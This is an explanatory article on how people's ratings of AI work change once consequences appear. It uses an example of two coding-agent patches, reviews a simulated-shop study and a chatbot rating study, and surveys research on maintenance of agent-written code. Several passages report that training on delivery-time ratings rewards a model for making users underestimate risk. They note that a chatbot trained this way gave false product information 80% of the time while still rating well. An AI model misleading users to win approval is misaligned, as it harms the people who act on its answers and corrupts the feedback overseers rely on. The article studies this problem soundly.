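# Rating AI work at delivery and again after its consequences: how to detect and interpret preference reversals

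## Rating the same AI work twice

People often rate the work they get from AI systems by pressing a thumbs-up, scoring it out of five, picking the better of two drafts or, if they write software, deciding whether a piece of code goes into the project. They make most of these judgements soon after delivery. AI companies use the ratings to compare systems and to train new ones through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs of the kind people preferred. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that users often give this feedback before they have acted on the output, checked its claims or experienced any of its consequences.

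Some consequences of AI work appear within hours, as with a bad recipe, but bad code can run for months before anyone notices a problem. One way to account for late consequences is to ask the same person to rate the same output again later. If the two ratings differ, the reason is hard to identify because several quite different processes can produce the same change of mind.

Software is a natural place to study this because its problems tend to appear late and AI now writes so much of it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a self-reported figure of more than 80% for the share of the company's merged code written by its own model, Claude.

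### The two patches

Suppose a developer asks an AI coding agent to fix a bug and gets two patches, or sets of changes to the program, of which she will use one. Patch A saves her 10 hours now compared with writing the fix by hand, but it may break in three months, and the repair would then take 16 hours. Patch B saves 5 hours and needs no repair.

Call the chance of the repair $p$. If patch A breaks, it has cost her 6 hours overall (10 saved, 16 spent). If it holds, she keeps all 10. Nothing in between can happen to her, though the average over many such patches is

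$$10 - 16p \text{ hours.}$$

Patch A saves more time than patch B on average when $10 - 16p$ is above 5, that is, when the chance of repair is below 5/16, or about 31%. It saves time over writing the code by hand when that chance is below 10/16, or 62.5%. Between those figures, patch A is worth accepting only if patch B is not available. On average, patch A saves her 8.4 hours at a repair chance of 10%, 6 hours at 25% and 2 hours at 50%, but loses her 2.8 hours at 80%.

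These calculations assume that the developer cares only about average hours and counts an hour of repair in three months as equal to an hour today. A developer with a deadline in three months might sensibly take patch B at a repair chance of 25%, and one with present bias (extra weight on whatever happens now) would count the later hour as less than an hour today.

### What a rating at delivery leaves out

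A delivery-time rating is a person's judgement of an AI output when they receive it, before its consequences are known. At that point the developer can read both patches, run the tests and see how much work each one saves her. She can't yet see the repair, so her rating of patch A includes a guess about it.

If she guesses that the chance of a repair is $q$ when the true chance is $p$, she values patch A at $10 - 16q$ hours, so her estimate of its average value is off by $16(p - q)$ hours. For example, if the true chance is 50% and she guesses 10%, she values patch A at 8.4 hours when its average value is 2 hours, and she prefers it to patch B when she should prefer patch B.

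*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this argument. It defines a user's utility as the sum of what happens to the user after acting on an AI system's output, and the user's "foresight value" as the utility the user expects, given their beliefs when the conversation ends. The AI output helps form those beliefs. In the patch example, neat comments and a confident description can lower $q$ while leaving $p$ unchanged. Training on delivery-time ratings then rewards the model for lowering $q$, which is a much worse problem than random errors in raters' guesses.

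Reviewing the work more closely at delivery would help somewhat. Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer over past changes to its code and reports that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents before they reached users, while about two thirds would still have got through.

Evidence from open-source projects points the same way. In these projects, a developer or an agent proposes code in a "pull request", and accepting it into the project is called merging. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests from five coding agents and found that 4.5% got a verified fix within 30 days. When all projects were pooled, these pull requests looked nearly the same as the rest on four signals visible at merging, such as review time and number of commits (saved steps of work). Within a single project,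 though, pull requests with many commits were more likely to need a fix. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) looks at code quality instead of later fixes, using a code-analysis tool run on the project before and after each of 1,210 merged bug-fix pull requests written by agents. It concludes that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of good code.

The stakes are large because much of the cost of software comes after acceptance. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an analysis by Boehm that puts maintenance at around 70% of the total.

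None of these records shows that anyone changed their mind, because a developer who has to fix a patch may not regret choosing it. If patch A breaks and the repair takes 2 hours instead of 16, she is still 8 hours ahead and has good reason to be glad she took it. Someone has to ask her whether her verdict changed.

### What the second rating adds

An after-consequence rating is the same person's judgement of the same output once bugs, maintenance work or other outcomes have appeared. It replaces the guess $q$ with an observation. Three months on, the developer knows whether patch A broke and, if it did, how long the repair took.

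However, she has observed only one outcome, not the repair chance itself. If the true chance was 25% and she guessed it correctly, she was right to take patch A, but one time in four she will still end up 6 hours down and wish she had taken patch B. If the chance was 50% and she guessed 10%, her choice was poor, but half the time patch A will hold and she will never find out. So a second rating is based on better information than the first about what happened, but only slightly better information about whether the first verdict was reasonable.

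The timing of the second rating also matters. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems in which people work with AI, sorts evaluations by time scale, from seconds to years, and warns that immediate ones may miss the consequences of using a system. A follow-up can also come too early. If the developer rates patch A again after six weeks, it still looks perfect. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed code for 180 days after merging. By then, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

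Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the error from following up early. If the payoff at each step lies within a fixed range, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, with $\gamma$ below 1, then stopping after $N$ steps misjudges the difference between two AI systems by at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$ times the width of that range. The error vanishes with a long enough wait, but with monthly steps and a $\gamma$ of 0.9, the bound after three months is still about 6.6 times that width, which rules out very little. In practice, evaluators have to choose the follow-up date from what they know about the work, such as when patches of this kind usually break.

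### Three kinds of change

"The rating changed" can mean three things, and they need separate names.

Between the two ratings, an output's score may fall, which is called a rating drop. The rater may also reject an output she accepted at delivery, or come to prefer whichever of two outputs she first liked less. Only these last two changes count as reversals here, because in both the verdict itself has changed.

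The table uses invented numbers to show how these can differ. The developer scores both patches from 0 to 10 and would accept any patch that scores 5 or more. At delivery she gives patch A an 8 and patch B a 6. The first three rows vary the size of the repair or which patch needs one, and the last row is the standard case.

| What happens in between | Patch A | Patch B | Change of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
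| A needs a 3-hour repair | 8 → 7 | 6 → 6 | None: A is still acceptable and still first |
| A needs a 7-hour repair | 8 → 5 | 6 → 6 | The order flips, but A is still acceptable |
| Both need an 11-hour repair | 8 → 3 | 6 → 2 | Both cross to reject, but A is still first |
| A needs the 16-hour repair | 8 → 2 | 6 → 6 | A crosses to reject and the order flips |

In the first row, patch A's score has fallen slightly, but the developer would make the same choice again. A preference can also reverse without either score falling. If patch B turns out to speed up some other task and its score rises from 6 to 9, it overtakes patch A, which has stayed at 8.

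A drop in the average rating doesn't show whether every rater lowered their score slightly or a few now reject the work. If ten developers all give patch A an 8 at delivery and a 7 later, the average drops by one point and none of them would reject the patch. If eight of them stay at 8 and two drop to 3, the average also drops by one point, but two of the ten would now reject it.

The question researchers ask raters limits what a study can find. Gebreegziabher and colleagues subtract each person's first score from the second, which measures how far ratings drop. Liang and colleagues also let buyers in a simulated shop keep or return the item, which measures whether buyers reverse their decision. Neither study had people rank the same two outputs twice. Results from code records similarly depend on how researchers weight the data. In earlier work, Rahman and colleagues found that agent-written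 lines went unmodified for longer than human-written lines in the same project when each pull request counted equally, but this result disappeared when each line counted equally.

### Why it has to be the same person

A within-subject design compares judgements made by the same person. In a between-subject design, one group rates the work at delivery and a different group rates it after the consequences. The between-subject design is easier to run, and its raters have no earlier answer to remember. It may be good enough for detecting drops in the average score.

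Comparing ratings from one group at delivery with ratings from another group after the consequences can't show how many people would reverse their preference. Suppose 60 of 100 developers prefer patch A at delivery, and 40 of a comparable 100 prefer it after the repair. Preference for patch A has fallen by 20 percentage points. If the same 100 people had answered both times, these totals could mean that only 20 changed sides, all from A to B, or that all 100 did, with 60 moving from A to B and 40 from B to A. The economist John List (2025) makes the general point in *The Experimentalist Looks Within* that comparing two groups gives the spread of results in each, whereas observing the same people in both conditions shows how each person's results in one relate to their results in the other.

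List also points out that a within-subject design needs three assumptions that a between-subject design does not. Everyone must stay in the study to the end ("balanced panel"), the answers people would give must not depend on the date ("temporal stability"), and the earlier condition must have no lasting effect on the later one ("causal transience"). List considers causal transience the hardest of the three to meet in most cases.

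When people rate the same AI work twice, their ratings can differ for reasons other than the work's consequences. The developer who first rated a patch may have changed jobs three months later. Developers' standards also change, perhaps because newer AI systems make an older patch look clumsy. And a person who has already scored a patch may remember the score. Experimenters often deal with order effects by giving half the participants the two conditions in the opposite order, but that is impossible here because people who have learned a patch's consequences can't then rate it without knowing them.

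Part of the problem can be handled with a control output, which the same person rates twice with no consequence shown in between, to measure how much ratings change anyway. Suppose the developer also rated a patch C at delivery and has heard nothing about it since. When rated again, patch A drops from 8 to 5 and patch C from 7 to 6. One of patch A's three lost points looks like ordinary drift, which leaves two to attribute to the repair. The same subtraction works for reversals if the raters also judge pairs of control outputs twice and the experimenter counts how many of those preferences flip.

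Patch C alone proves little, because a single score can move by a point by chance. A study needs many control outputs, and they should resemble the others in kind and in starting score. Even then, the controls can't make up for raters who dropped out. They also don't help if learning about a bug changes what a person remembers of the first rating, because nobody learned about a bug in patch C.

### What a reversal might mean

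Suppose the developer chose patch A in January and says in April that patch B was better. She may be an unreliable rater who would have switched without any new information. She may have learned something she could not have known in January and sensibly changed her mind. Knowing the outcome may have distorted her judgement, making the repair seem to have been predictable all along (hindsight bias) or a fair gamble seem like a bad decision because it lost (outcome bias). Her memory of the first rating may have influenced the second. Across a group, reversals may look common or rare only because certain people never gave a second rating. Or she may have known in January that the repair was likely but given it little weight because it was three months away, which would make the reversal a matter of time preference.

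## What happened when people rated AI answers a second time

Most experiments on people working with AI can't detect a reversal, because the participants never learn how things turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of human–AI decision making, only 6 of which gave participants feedback on outcomes. Two other studies come closer to the developer's situation, since they asked the same people to rate the same AI answers twice. Liang and colleagues did this in a simulated shop, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues during everyday use of chatbots.

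### Shoppers who found out what they had bought

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person did one of ten shopping tasks. In a typical task, the shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, but the product list hid the resolution, so the only way to find out was to ask the shop's chatbot. After at most two rounds of questions, the shopper bought something or left, and then rated their satisfaction with the chatbot from 1 to 5.

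Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everybody rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it. The median participant finished in just under five minutes. The researchers excluded anyone who took less than 90 seconds or couldn't give a reasonable two-sentence explanation of their ratings.

Twenty people did each task, with ten randomly assigned to each of two chatbots. Both chatbots started as Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and differed only in their further training. To train the "immediate-feedback model", an AI stand-in for the customer judged each conversation as soon as it ended. To train the "hindsight model", the stand-in was given the outcome of the purchase before judging.

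| | Immediate-feedback model | Hindsight model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after deciding | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The benefit is 0 for a shopper who left without buying and −1 for one who bought an item without the required feature. It is 1 for a shopper who bought an item with the feature, or less if the shopper wanted a low price and overpaid.

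At delivery, shoppers liked the two chatbots about equally. Once buyers knew what they had bought, the immediate-feedback model's rating fell by 1.09 points, while the hindsight model's barely changed. Liang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the immediate-feedback model's delivery-time ratings and the shoppers' benefit (p = 0.47), so those ratings did little to predict which purchases would go wrong. For the hindsight model, the correlation was significant (p = 0.0005). The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were no real one.

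The explanation is that the immediate-feedback model had a false-information rate of 80% across the ten tasks, while the hindsight model's rate was zero.

### Returning the television

Liang and colleagues measured regret by whether buyers returned the item when they had the chance. A return is a reversal because the shopper rejects something they had accepted. However, shoppers rate the chatbot rather than the television they return, so someone could send the television back and still think the chatbot was quick and polite.

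Ratings and returns also diverged in the results. The hindsight model's average rating rose by 0.02 points, but its regret rate was 23%. Comparing only average satisfaction at follow-up would not have revealed any of those reversals.

The 64% regret rate is hard to apply to real purchases. These shoppers didn't want a television. The experimenters gave them an absolute requirement and then told some of them that their item didn't meet it, so returning the item was close to following the instructions. The choice is less clear-cut for the developer with patch A, because she has to weigh the hours saved against the hours spent on the repair.

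Luck also plays no part in the shopping example, because the television either had 8K resolution or didn't when the chatbot recommended it. The second rating therefore corrects a false belief about a fixed fact, whereas the repair to patch A may depend on events nobody could have foreseen in January.

In a separate check, Liang and colleagues had people use the chatbots of two shops and pick the one they preferred, which is closer to the choice between two patches. The check tested whether the AI stand-in agreed with real people, and its preference matched the majority's in all ten tasks. People gave their preference only once, so the check can't show whether anyone would have switched shops later.

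### The shoppers who bought nothing

Non-buyers are a natural comparison group because they rated the same chatbot twice, minutes apart, and learned nothing in between. Their ratings serve the same purpose as patch C did for the developer.

Unfortunately, the published averages pool buyers and non-buyers. They do at least limit how many non-buyers there were. The benefit is 0 for a non-buyer and lies between −1 and 1 for a buyer, so the average of the squared benefit can't exceed the share of people who bought. For the immediate-feedback model, the mean benefit was −0.16 and its standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 0.87. The average square is then

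$$0.87^2 + (-0.16)^2 \approx 0.78.$$

At least about 78% of these shoppers must have bought something. If the non-buyers didn't change their ratings, the buyers' ratings fell by an average of between 1.09 points (if everyone bought) and 1.4 points (if 78% did).

Even with separate figures, non-buyers would be an imperfect control because they chose not to buy. Some may have distrusted the chatbot from the start, and it may have told others that nothing in the shop was suitable. Either reason could have made their ratings change differently from the buyers'.

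Users of the hindsight model also rated twice, and by the same calculation more than half of them bought something and learned the outcome. Their average rating stayed the same. Rating again and learning the outcome are therefore not enough to lower ratings on average, so the drop for the immediate-feedback model looks like a response to bad news.

### Whether the tests compared each person with themselves

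Each shopper gave two ratings, so the obvious test is a paired one, which uses the change in each person's score. The published p-values appear to come from unpaired tests, which treat the earlier and later ratings as if they came from two separate groups of 100 people. Liang and colleagues call the two sets of ratings "Group 1" and "Group 2", and unpaired t-tests on the published means and standard deviations closely reproduce their p-values. For the fall in the immediate-feedback model's ratings, a one-tailed test gives about 5 in a billion, and the published value is 4 in a billion, a difference small enough to be explained by rounding. For the hindsight model, a two-tailed test gives 0.90, which matches the published value.

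This does no harm to the main result. Pairing leaves the average change as it is and alters only its standard error, which depends on how closely people's two ratings go together. In the worst conceivable case, where the people who started highest ended lowest, the standard error would be

$$\frac{0.94 + 1.55}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.25 \text{ points},$$

where 0.94 and 1.55 are the standard deviations of the two sets of ratings. A fall of 1.09 points is still more than four times as large.

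Shoppers disagreed much more once they knew the outcomes. The standard deviation of their ratings rose from 0.94 to 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some shoppers probably kept their high scores while others dropped to the bottom of the scale, but the study's averages can't show how many did each.

Llama-3-8B is also a very old model, and its 80% rate of false information can't be used to estimate the rate for current systems. A more truthful chatbot would disappoint fewer buyers, so ratings would fall less on average. People's reactions to learning that an answer misled them are less likely to have changed since 2024.

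### Eight people and their email

Gebreegziabher and colleagues wanted ratings from real use, so they built BITE, a Chrome extension that works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. After a conversation on one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework, BITE prompts the user to rate the answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, trust, clarity and harmfulness. It then monitors Gmail for a sign that the user has acted on the answer.

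When an email falls under the same topic as an earlier conversation, BITE divides the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in the two together. It prompts the user for a second rating if the result is above 0.5. This rule is strict, since an email and a conversation with 100 distinct words each would need at least 67 in common. An email with 50 distinct words could never match a conversation with 300, because the result can't exceed 50/300, or about 0.17. The topic labels are also rough: the model that assigned them got 77% right in a test on 200 conversations.

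A matching email suggests that the user did something with the answer, but it doesn't show whether the result was good or bad. One participant, an estate agent, had been "100% sure" of a policy because she had read about it in a chatbot's answer. After people replied to her email, she checked another source and found that the policy had been repealed. Another participant raised his accuracy and relevance scores for help with a school project after reading several papers and thinking it over. The averages combine both kinds of second rating, although only the estate agent's clearly followed a real consequence.

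Eight people used BITE for two weeks. All were under 35 and five were students, which helps explain why 69% of the captured conversations were about homework. Participants rated 71 of the 182 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart.

| Quality rated | Changes between the two ratings | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 32 fell, 8 rose | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 fell, none rose | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | All changes were towards more harm | 0.083 |
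| Accuracy | Changes in both directions, widely spread | Not significant |
| Relevance | Changes in both directions, slightly down on average | Not significant |

Trust fell four times as often as it rose, and the average fall was 0.38 points, about a third of the fall in the simulated shop. The paper's chart plots the first score minus the second, so a positive average of 0.38 has to be a fall, which agrees with the counts in the table. However, one version of the paper's text describes the same 80–20 split as a rise in trust and supports this with an interview in which a participant credits "what actions I took".

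These ratings dropped, but there is little sign that preferences reversed. BITE didn't measure whether people would now reject an answer they had accepted. In daily check-ins over the same two weeks, participants kept reporting that they agreed with the chatbots' answers and acted on them.

### Twenty-nine falls and a p-value of 0.068

The p-value of 0.068 for clarity looks odd, given that all 29 changes were falls. If rises and falls were equally likely, 29 changes would all go the same way about once in 270 million tries. Gebreegziabher and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the falls outweigh the rises. For 29 separate falls, this test should give a p-value of around 0.000003 or lower.

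The paper doesn't state what the test counted as one observation, but the numbers point to the participant instead of the conversation. Suppose the test used each person's average change in clarity, and $n$ people had changed, all of them downwards. The usual approximation to the test then gives

$$z = \frac{n(n+1)/4}{\sqrt{n(n+1)(2n+1)/24}},$$

where a larger $z$ means a smaller p-value. With $n = 4$, $z$ is about 1.83 and the p-value is 0.068, just as published. Three people with equal changes would give 0.083, the published figure for harmfulness, after the standard correction for ties. Trust fits the same pattern, in that a simple sign test on 32 falls and 8 rises gives about 0.0002 if every conversation counts separately, far below the published 0.045.

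If this reading is correct, four people supplied all 29 drops in clarity ratings. Testing by participant is then the right choice, because one person who becomes stricter over the fortnight could lower a dozen ratings, and that would be no evidence about other people. But with only four people changing, an exact version of the test can't produce a p-value below 2/16, or 0.125, however many conversations each of them rated. The study was therefore too small to show whether clarity ratings are stable, and the p-value of 0.068 is no evidence that they are.

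The trust result is also fragile because it comes from one of five tests. If none of the five qualities had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. The tests probably aren't independent, since someone who stops trusting an answer may also mark down its accuracy, but a single p-value of 0.045 among five tests with eight people is still weak evidence.

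The limits of the rating scale may also explain why no clarity rating rose. Chatbots usually write clearly, and if most answers first got the maximum score of 5 for clarity, those scores could only stay the same or fall. Ordinary inconsistency in how people rate would then lower some scores, which would look like disappointment.

### Control and realism

The simulated shop study is much better controlled. Liang and colleagues knew which items met the requirement, so they could compare people's ratings with what had happened to them. They assigned participants to chatbots at random, and each participant contributed one pair of ratings, so no one strict rater could dominate the results. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no independent measure of outcomes. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight bias, and that the prompts may have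 made people more critical.

BITE's advantage is that its participants asked their own questions and faced the consequences of the answers, while nobody in the shop had anything comparable at stake. The estate agent, for example, had already emailed the policy to other people when it turned out to be out of date.

In both studies, people gave the second rating soon after the first. A shopper's standards and circumstances have little time to change in a few minutes, which makes the fall in ratings easier to interpret, but so short a delay excludes most of what happens to a developer between January and April. Forty-four hours is long enough to use a recipe or hand in homework, but patch A would still look perfect after that time.

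Both studies would also have benefited from a randomly chosen group that rated again without learning anything new. In the shop, this would have meant telling only half of the buyers whether their item met the requirement.

### Developers and their code

A small search of research preprints found no study in which developers rated AI-written code, waited until bugs appeared and then rated the same code again, though one may exist elsewhere. BITE could not have provided this data because it classes coding as "other" and doesn't track it. In interviews, however, its participants described changing their minds after running code a chatbot had written.

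The nearest substitute is a study of how programmers' opinion of a tool changed over time. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 computer science students about their trust in GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They did so before a lecture on Copilot, at the end of it, and after a 10-day project in which the students used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. About half the students had never used Copilot before. On average, the students' trust rose throughout. Those who explained a rise often mentioned seeing Copilot get things right, and incorrect suggestions were one of the main reasons students gave for a fall.

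People can come to trust a tool more even as their rating of one piece of its work falls sharply. Suppose the developer has accepted 40 patches from her coding agent since January and only patch A has broken. She might cut patch A's score from 8 to 2 and still trust the agent more than she did at the start. The students' last survey also came at the end of the project, before anyone had to maintain the new feature.

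Surveys of working developers have a similar gap. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 71% of participants were satisfied or very satisfied with AI coding tools and 11.3% were dissatisfied. 61.3% said their reliance on the tools had increased since they first adopted them, and 14.5% said it had decreased. Participants answered the reliance question once, from memory, and about the tools in general, so a developer could report greater reliance while regretting several particular patches.

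*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) compares ratings by the same reviewer, but only at the start of a review. It asked people how much they initially trust pull requests written by AI and by humans. Of the respondents, 64.9% gave the AI-written ones a lower score, 24.3% gave both the same score and 10.9% gave the AI-written ones a higher score. The median gap was one point.

That gap matters to anyone planning to ask developers to rate code twice. A reviewer who marks AI code down at delivery may already be allowing for a later repair, which in the patch example means a higher guess $q$. When the repair comes, she should be less surprised than a colleague who trusted the patch completely, and her score should fall less. A small drop in her rating could therefore mean either that the code caused little trouble or that she had expected the trouble.

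## When the costs of AI-written code appear

Before asking the developer about patch A a second time, a researcher must wait until something has happened to it and choose a date to ask. Software projects help with both because they keep a dated record of every change. Most use Git, whose "git blame" command shows which change last touched a given line. A researcher can therefore start from the lines an AI agent added and find the first later change to each one. Several teams have done this, and they disagree about whether agent-written code needs more work afterwards than human-written code.

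### Events that could prompt a second rating

The clearest event is a bug fix, like the 16-hour repair of patch A. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted a fix when a later pull request edited the same file within 30 days and a further check confirmed that it was fixing a bug. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary of the study, which covered 218 projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written pull requests as for human-written ones.

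A project can also revert a change, which means undoing it completely. Reverting a change looks more like rejecting it than fixing it does, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, uses reverts as a yes-or-no outcome. However, reverts provide only limited evidence. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, projects reverted agent-written lines at 1.42 times the rate of human-written ones, but the data were consistent with anything from 0.57 to 3.54 times. A team may also revert a good patch because it clashes with a release.

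Security flaws are harder to date. The same study ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known kinds of security weakness, on the files in each commit before and after the change. Per line of code changed, agents introduced 1.14 times as many warnings as people did, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. Some of these may be false alarms. The developer could also have run Semgrep on patch A before accepting it, so she learns something new from a later warning only if she didn't. It would be better to ask her again on the day someone reports or exploits the flaw.

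Code can also be slow to modify, but no separate event reveals this cost. People notice it only when they have to change the code.

### Tracing later changes back to an agent's lines

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* covers 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. To track each line added in that period, the researchers replayed later changes in order, updated the line's position as the code around it moved, and checked the result with git blame. Each line either survived to the end of the period or had a "terminal commit" that changed or deleted it.

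The study compared agent-written and human-written lines using a hazard ratio. For changes of all kinds, the ratio was 1.11, meaning that at any given moment, an agent-written line that had survived so far was an estimated 11% more likely to be changed than a human-written one. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) was 0.85 to 1.45, so there may be no difference. For corrective changes, which are bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, the ratio was 1.49, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12.

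The raw survival figures seem to contradict this, since 75.8% of agent-written lines survived and only 65.6% of human-written lines did. But the agent-written lines were younger on average, so they had had less time to change. The hazard ratio accounts for this difference in age and compares lines only within the same project.

Projects differed greatly in how much maintenance agent-written code needed relative to human-written code. This relative maintenance was higher in projects that merged a larger share of their pull requests without review, by about 6% for each extra 10 percentage points. This is only a correlation, and the six project characteristics in the analysis together explained 6% of the variation between projects.

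### Files that agents created

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. The study followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 projects, each for at least six months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the human ones, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole period, the agents' files received 181 bug-fix commits and the human files 284.

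The two studies conflict partly because they look at different code. Sawada and colleagues include only new files, whereas *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* follows every added line, including lines that agents put into existing files. Patches A and B fix a bug in an existing program, so Sawada and colleagues' study would probably not include them. A new file may also have few other parts of the program depending on it, so it is less likely to break something.

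The studies also cover different periods. Agents created the files in the file study between December 2024 and July 2025, while the line study continued until May 2026. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so neither study's rates should be applied directly to a patch delivered today.

### How one pull request changed the verdict

Rahman and colleagues tested how much such disagreements come from measurement. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects and varied nine choices researchers must make. For code from Devin, an agent that developers give whole tasks to, the result depended on what the researchers counted.

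| How the comparison counts Devin's code | Hazard ratio against human code | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of consecutive added lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Each line counts once, without the largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Each line counts once, only pull requests followed for 8 months or more | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |

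When every line counts equally, Devin's code looks durable largely because of a single pull request. It added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the data, and later commits changed only 4.8% of them.

The last row shows problems mainly because the set of pull requests changed, and the longer wait added almost nothing. Requiring eight months of follow-up removed 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests, including the huge one. When Rahman and colleagues followed the remaining pull requests for only five months, the ratio was 1.72.

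How researchers track a line of code also matters. Some identify it by its number in the file, so if someone inserts a line at the top, everything below it appears to have changed. In a hand check of 299 lines, this method was right in only 36% of the cases where it reported a change, while following the line itself through moves and renamed files was right in 99%. A researcher relying on line numbers would often ask the developer to reconsider patch A because of a change that never happened.

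Treating lines of code as independent can also create an apparent difference, because a single commit that deletes hundreds of lines is then counted as hundreds of events. Rahman and colleagues compared Devin's code with human code across projects in 22 ways. When they treated lines as independent, they found that people changed Devin's code sooner in 15 of the comparisons. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, they found this in only 3, no more than chance would produce.

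The result for agents that developers supervise more closely was more consistent. Code from these agents, mainly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in 42 of 44 estimates, although many of the differences were not significant.

The pull request is the natural unit for a second rating because the developer accepted or rejected patch A as a whole. Counting each line as a separate rating would give a large patch thousands of ratings, even though the developer has only one opinion of it.

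### Code that is slow to change

Records of later changes can't show how hard each change was to make. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, measured this difficulty in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these programs at random and developed it further without AI.

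The second group took about as long to work on code written with an AI assistant as on code written without one. Borg and colleagues also found no significant difference in the quality of the code this group produced. Any benefit or harm to later work was too small for the experiment to detect, while the median time for the first task was 30.7% lower with AI.

Random assignment makes this much better evidence about later effort than any count of edits. But the experiment ran in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and the AI assistants it tested mostly completed code or answered questions while a person wrote the program. That person probably read the code more closely than someone who accepts an agent's finished patch. Developers today would also often use an agent for the second task, which could make awkward code easier to change.

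*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a registered report, which sets out a study's method before there are any results. The planned study is about "technical debt", meaning shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. The researchers will take bugs and other issues that people resolved before 2021, restore each project to its state just before the fix, and have AI agents write their own fixes. They will then score both versions with analysis tools and compare how quickly debt builds up over successive releases.

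This is close to the choice between patches A and B, because both fixes start from the same code and address the same problem. But nobody will use the agents' versions, so no user will run into their bugs. The human fixes have also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

### An edit is not a complaint

Developers often change good code. In the agents' files that Sawada and colleagues followed, 21.8% of later commits added features and 11.7% fixed bugs. If the developer extends patch A in March because users liked it and wanted more, the project's history shows an edit, but she has no reason to lower her rating.

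Rahman and colleagues describe a commit, with a message beginning "fix:", that was the first to change 128 lines written by Devin. It only reformatted them to satisfy an automatic formatting check. Across their data, 18.8% of changes to the content of a line altered only whitespace.

Researchers therefore have to work out why each change happened, and their method can change the result. Rahman and colleagues compared their classifiers with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Keyword rules scored 0.38, while three language models scored around 0.7, about the same as the agreement between two people. After correcting for the models' errors, they found that about a quarter of the commits that changed agent-written code fixed a defect, the same share as for human-written code.

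That result casts some doubt on the 49% higher rate of corrective changes in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with labels from language models, and neither was significant. The original study used more careful labeling rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and reported a kappa of 0.94 on 100 commits. Its finding may well be right, but it depends heavily on those labels.

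A lack of edits is ambiguous too. If patch A goes unchanged for a year, it may be excellent, or developers may be afraid to change it. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may leave agent-written code alone because they find it hard to understand or because the program rarely runs it.

### Which patch caused the cost

If the developer merges a bug fix a week after patch A, the fix may have nothing to do with patch A, because people who write a lot of code also fix a lot of bugs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that after 45.5% of merged pull requests, the same author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days.

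Fixes were 5.3 percentage points more common after pull requests labelled as AI-written, but new features, which defects shouldn't affect, were also 4.8 points more common. The excess of fixes over features, estimated directly, was 0.3 points and easily explained by chance (p = 0.78). Developers who submitted AI-written pull requests were busier the following week, so the extra fixes are not good evidence of defects. The researchers call the result suggestive because they couldn't see which files each fix changed.

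Tracing individual lines gives a much closer link, but one commit can still repair several people's work. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* found that about 21% of terminal commits changed both agent-written and human-written lines, and excluded these commits when comparing the kinds of maintenance each received. Rahman and colleagues also cite research in which up to 15% of bug fixes contained unrelated changes. If the repair to patch A took 16 hours, including 4 spent tidying up something else, only 12 hours are attributable to patch A.

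Line tracing can also miss repair work completely. Suppose patch A makes a function return minutes instead of hours, and a colleague repairs this by changing the code that calls the function. The repair leaves patch A's lines unchanged, so line tracing doesn't connect it to the patch. To catch such cases, researchers would have to ask whoever made the repair why it was needed and how long it took.

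### Who does the repair

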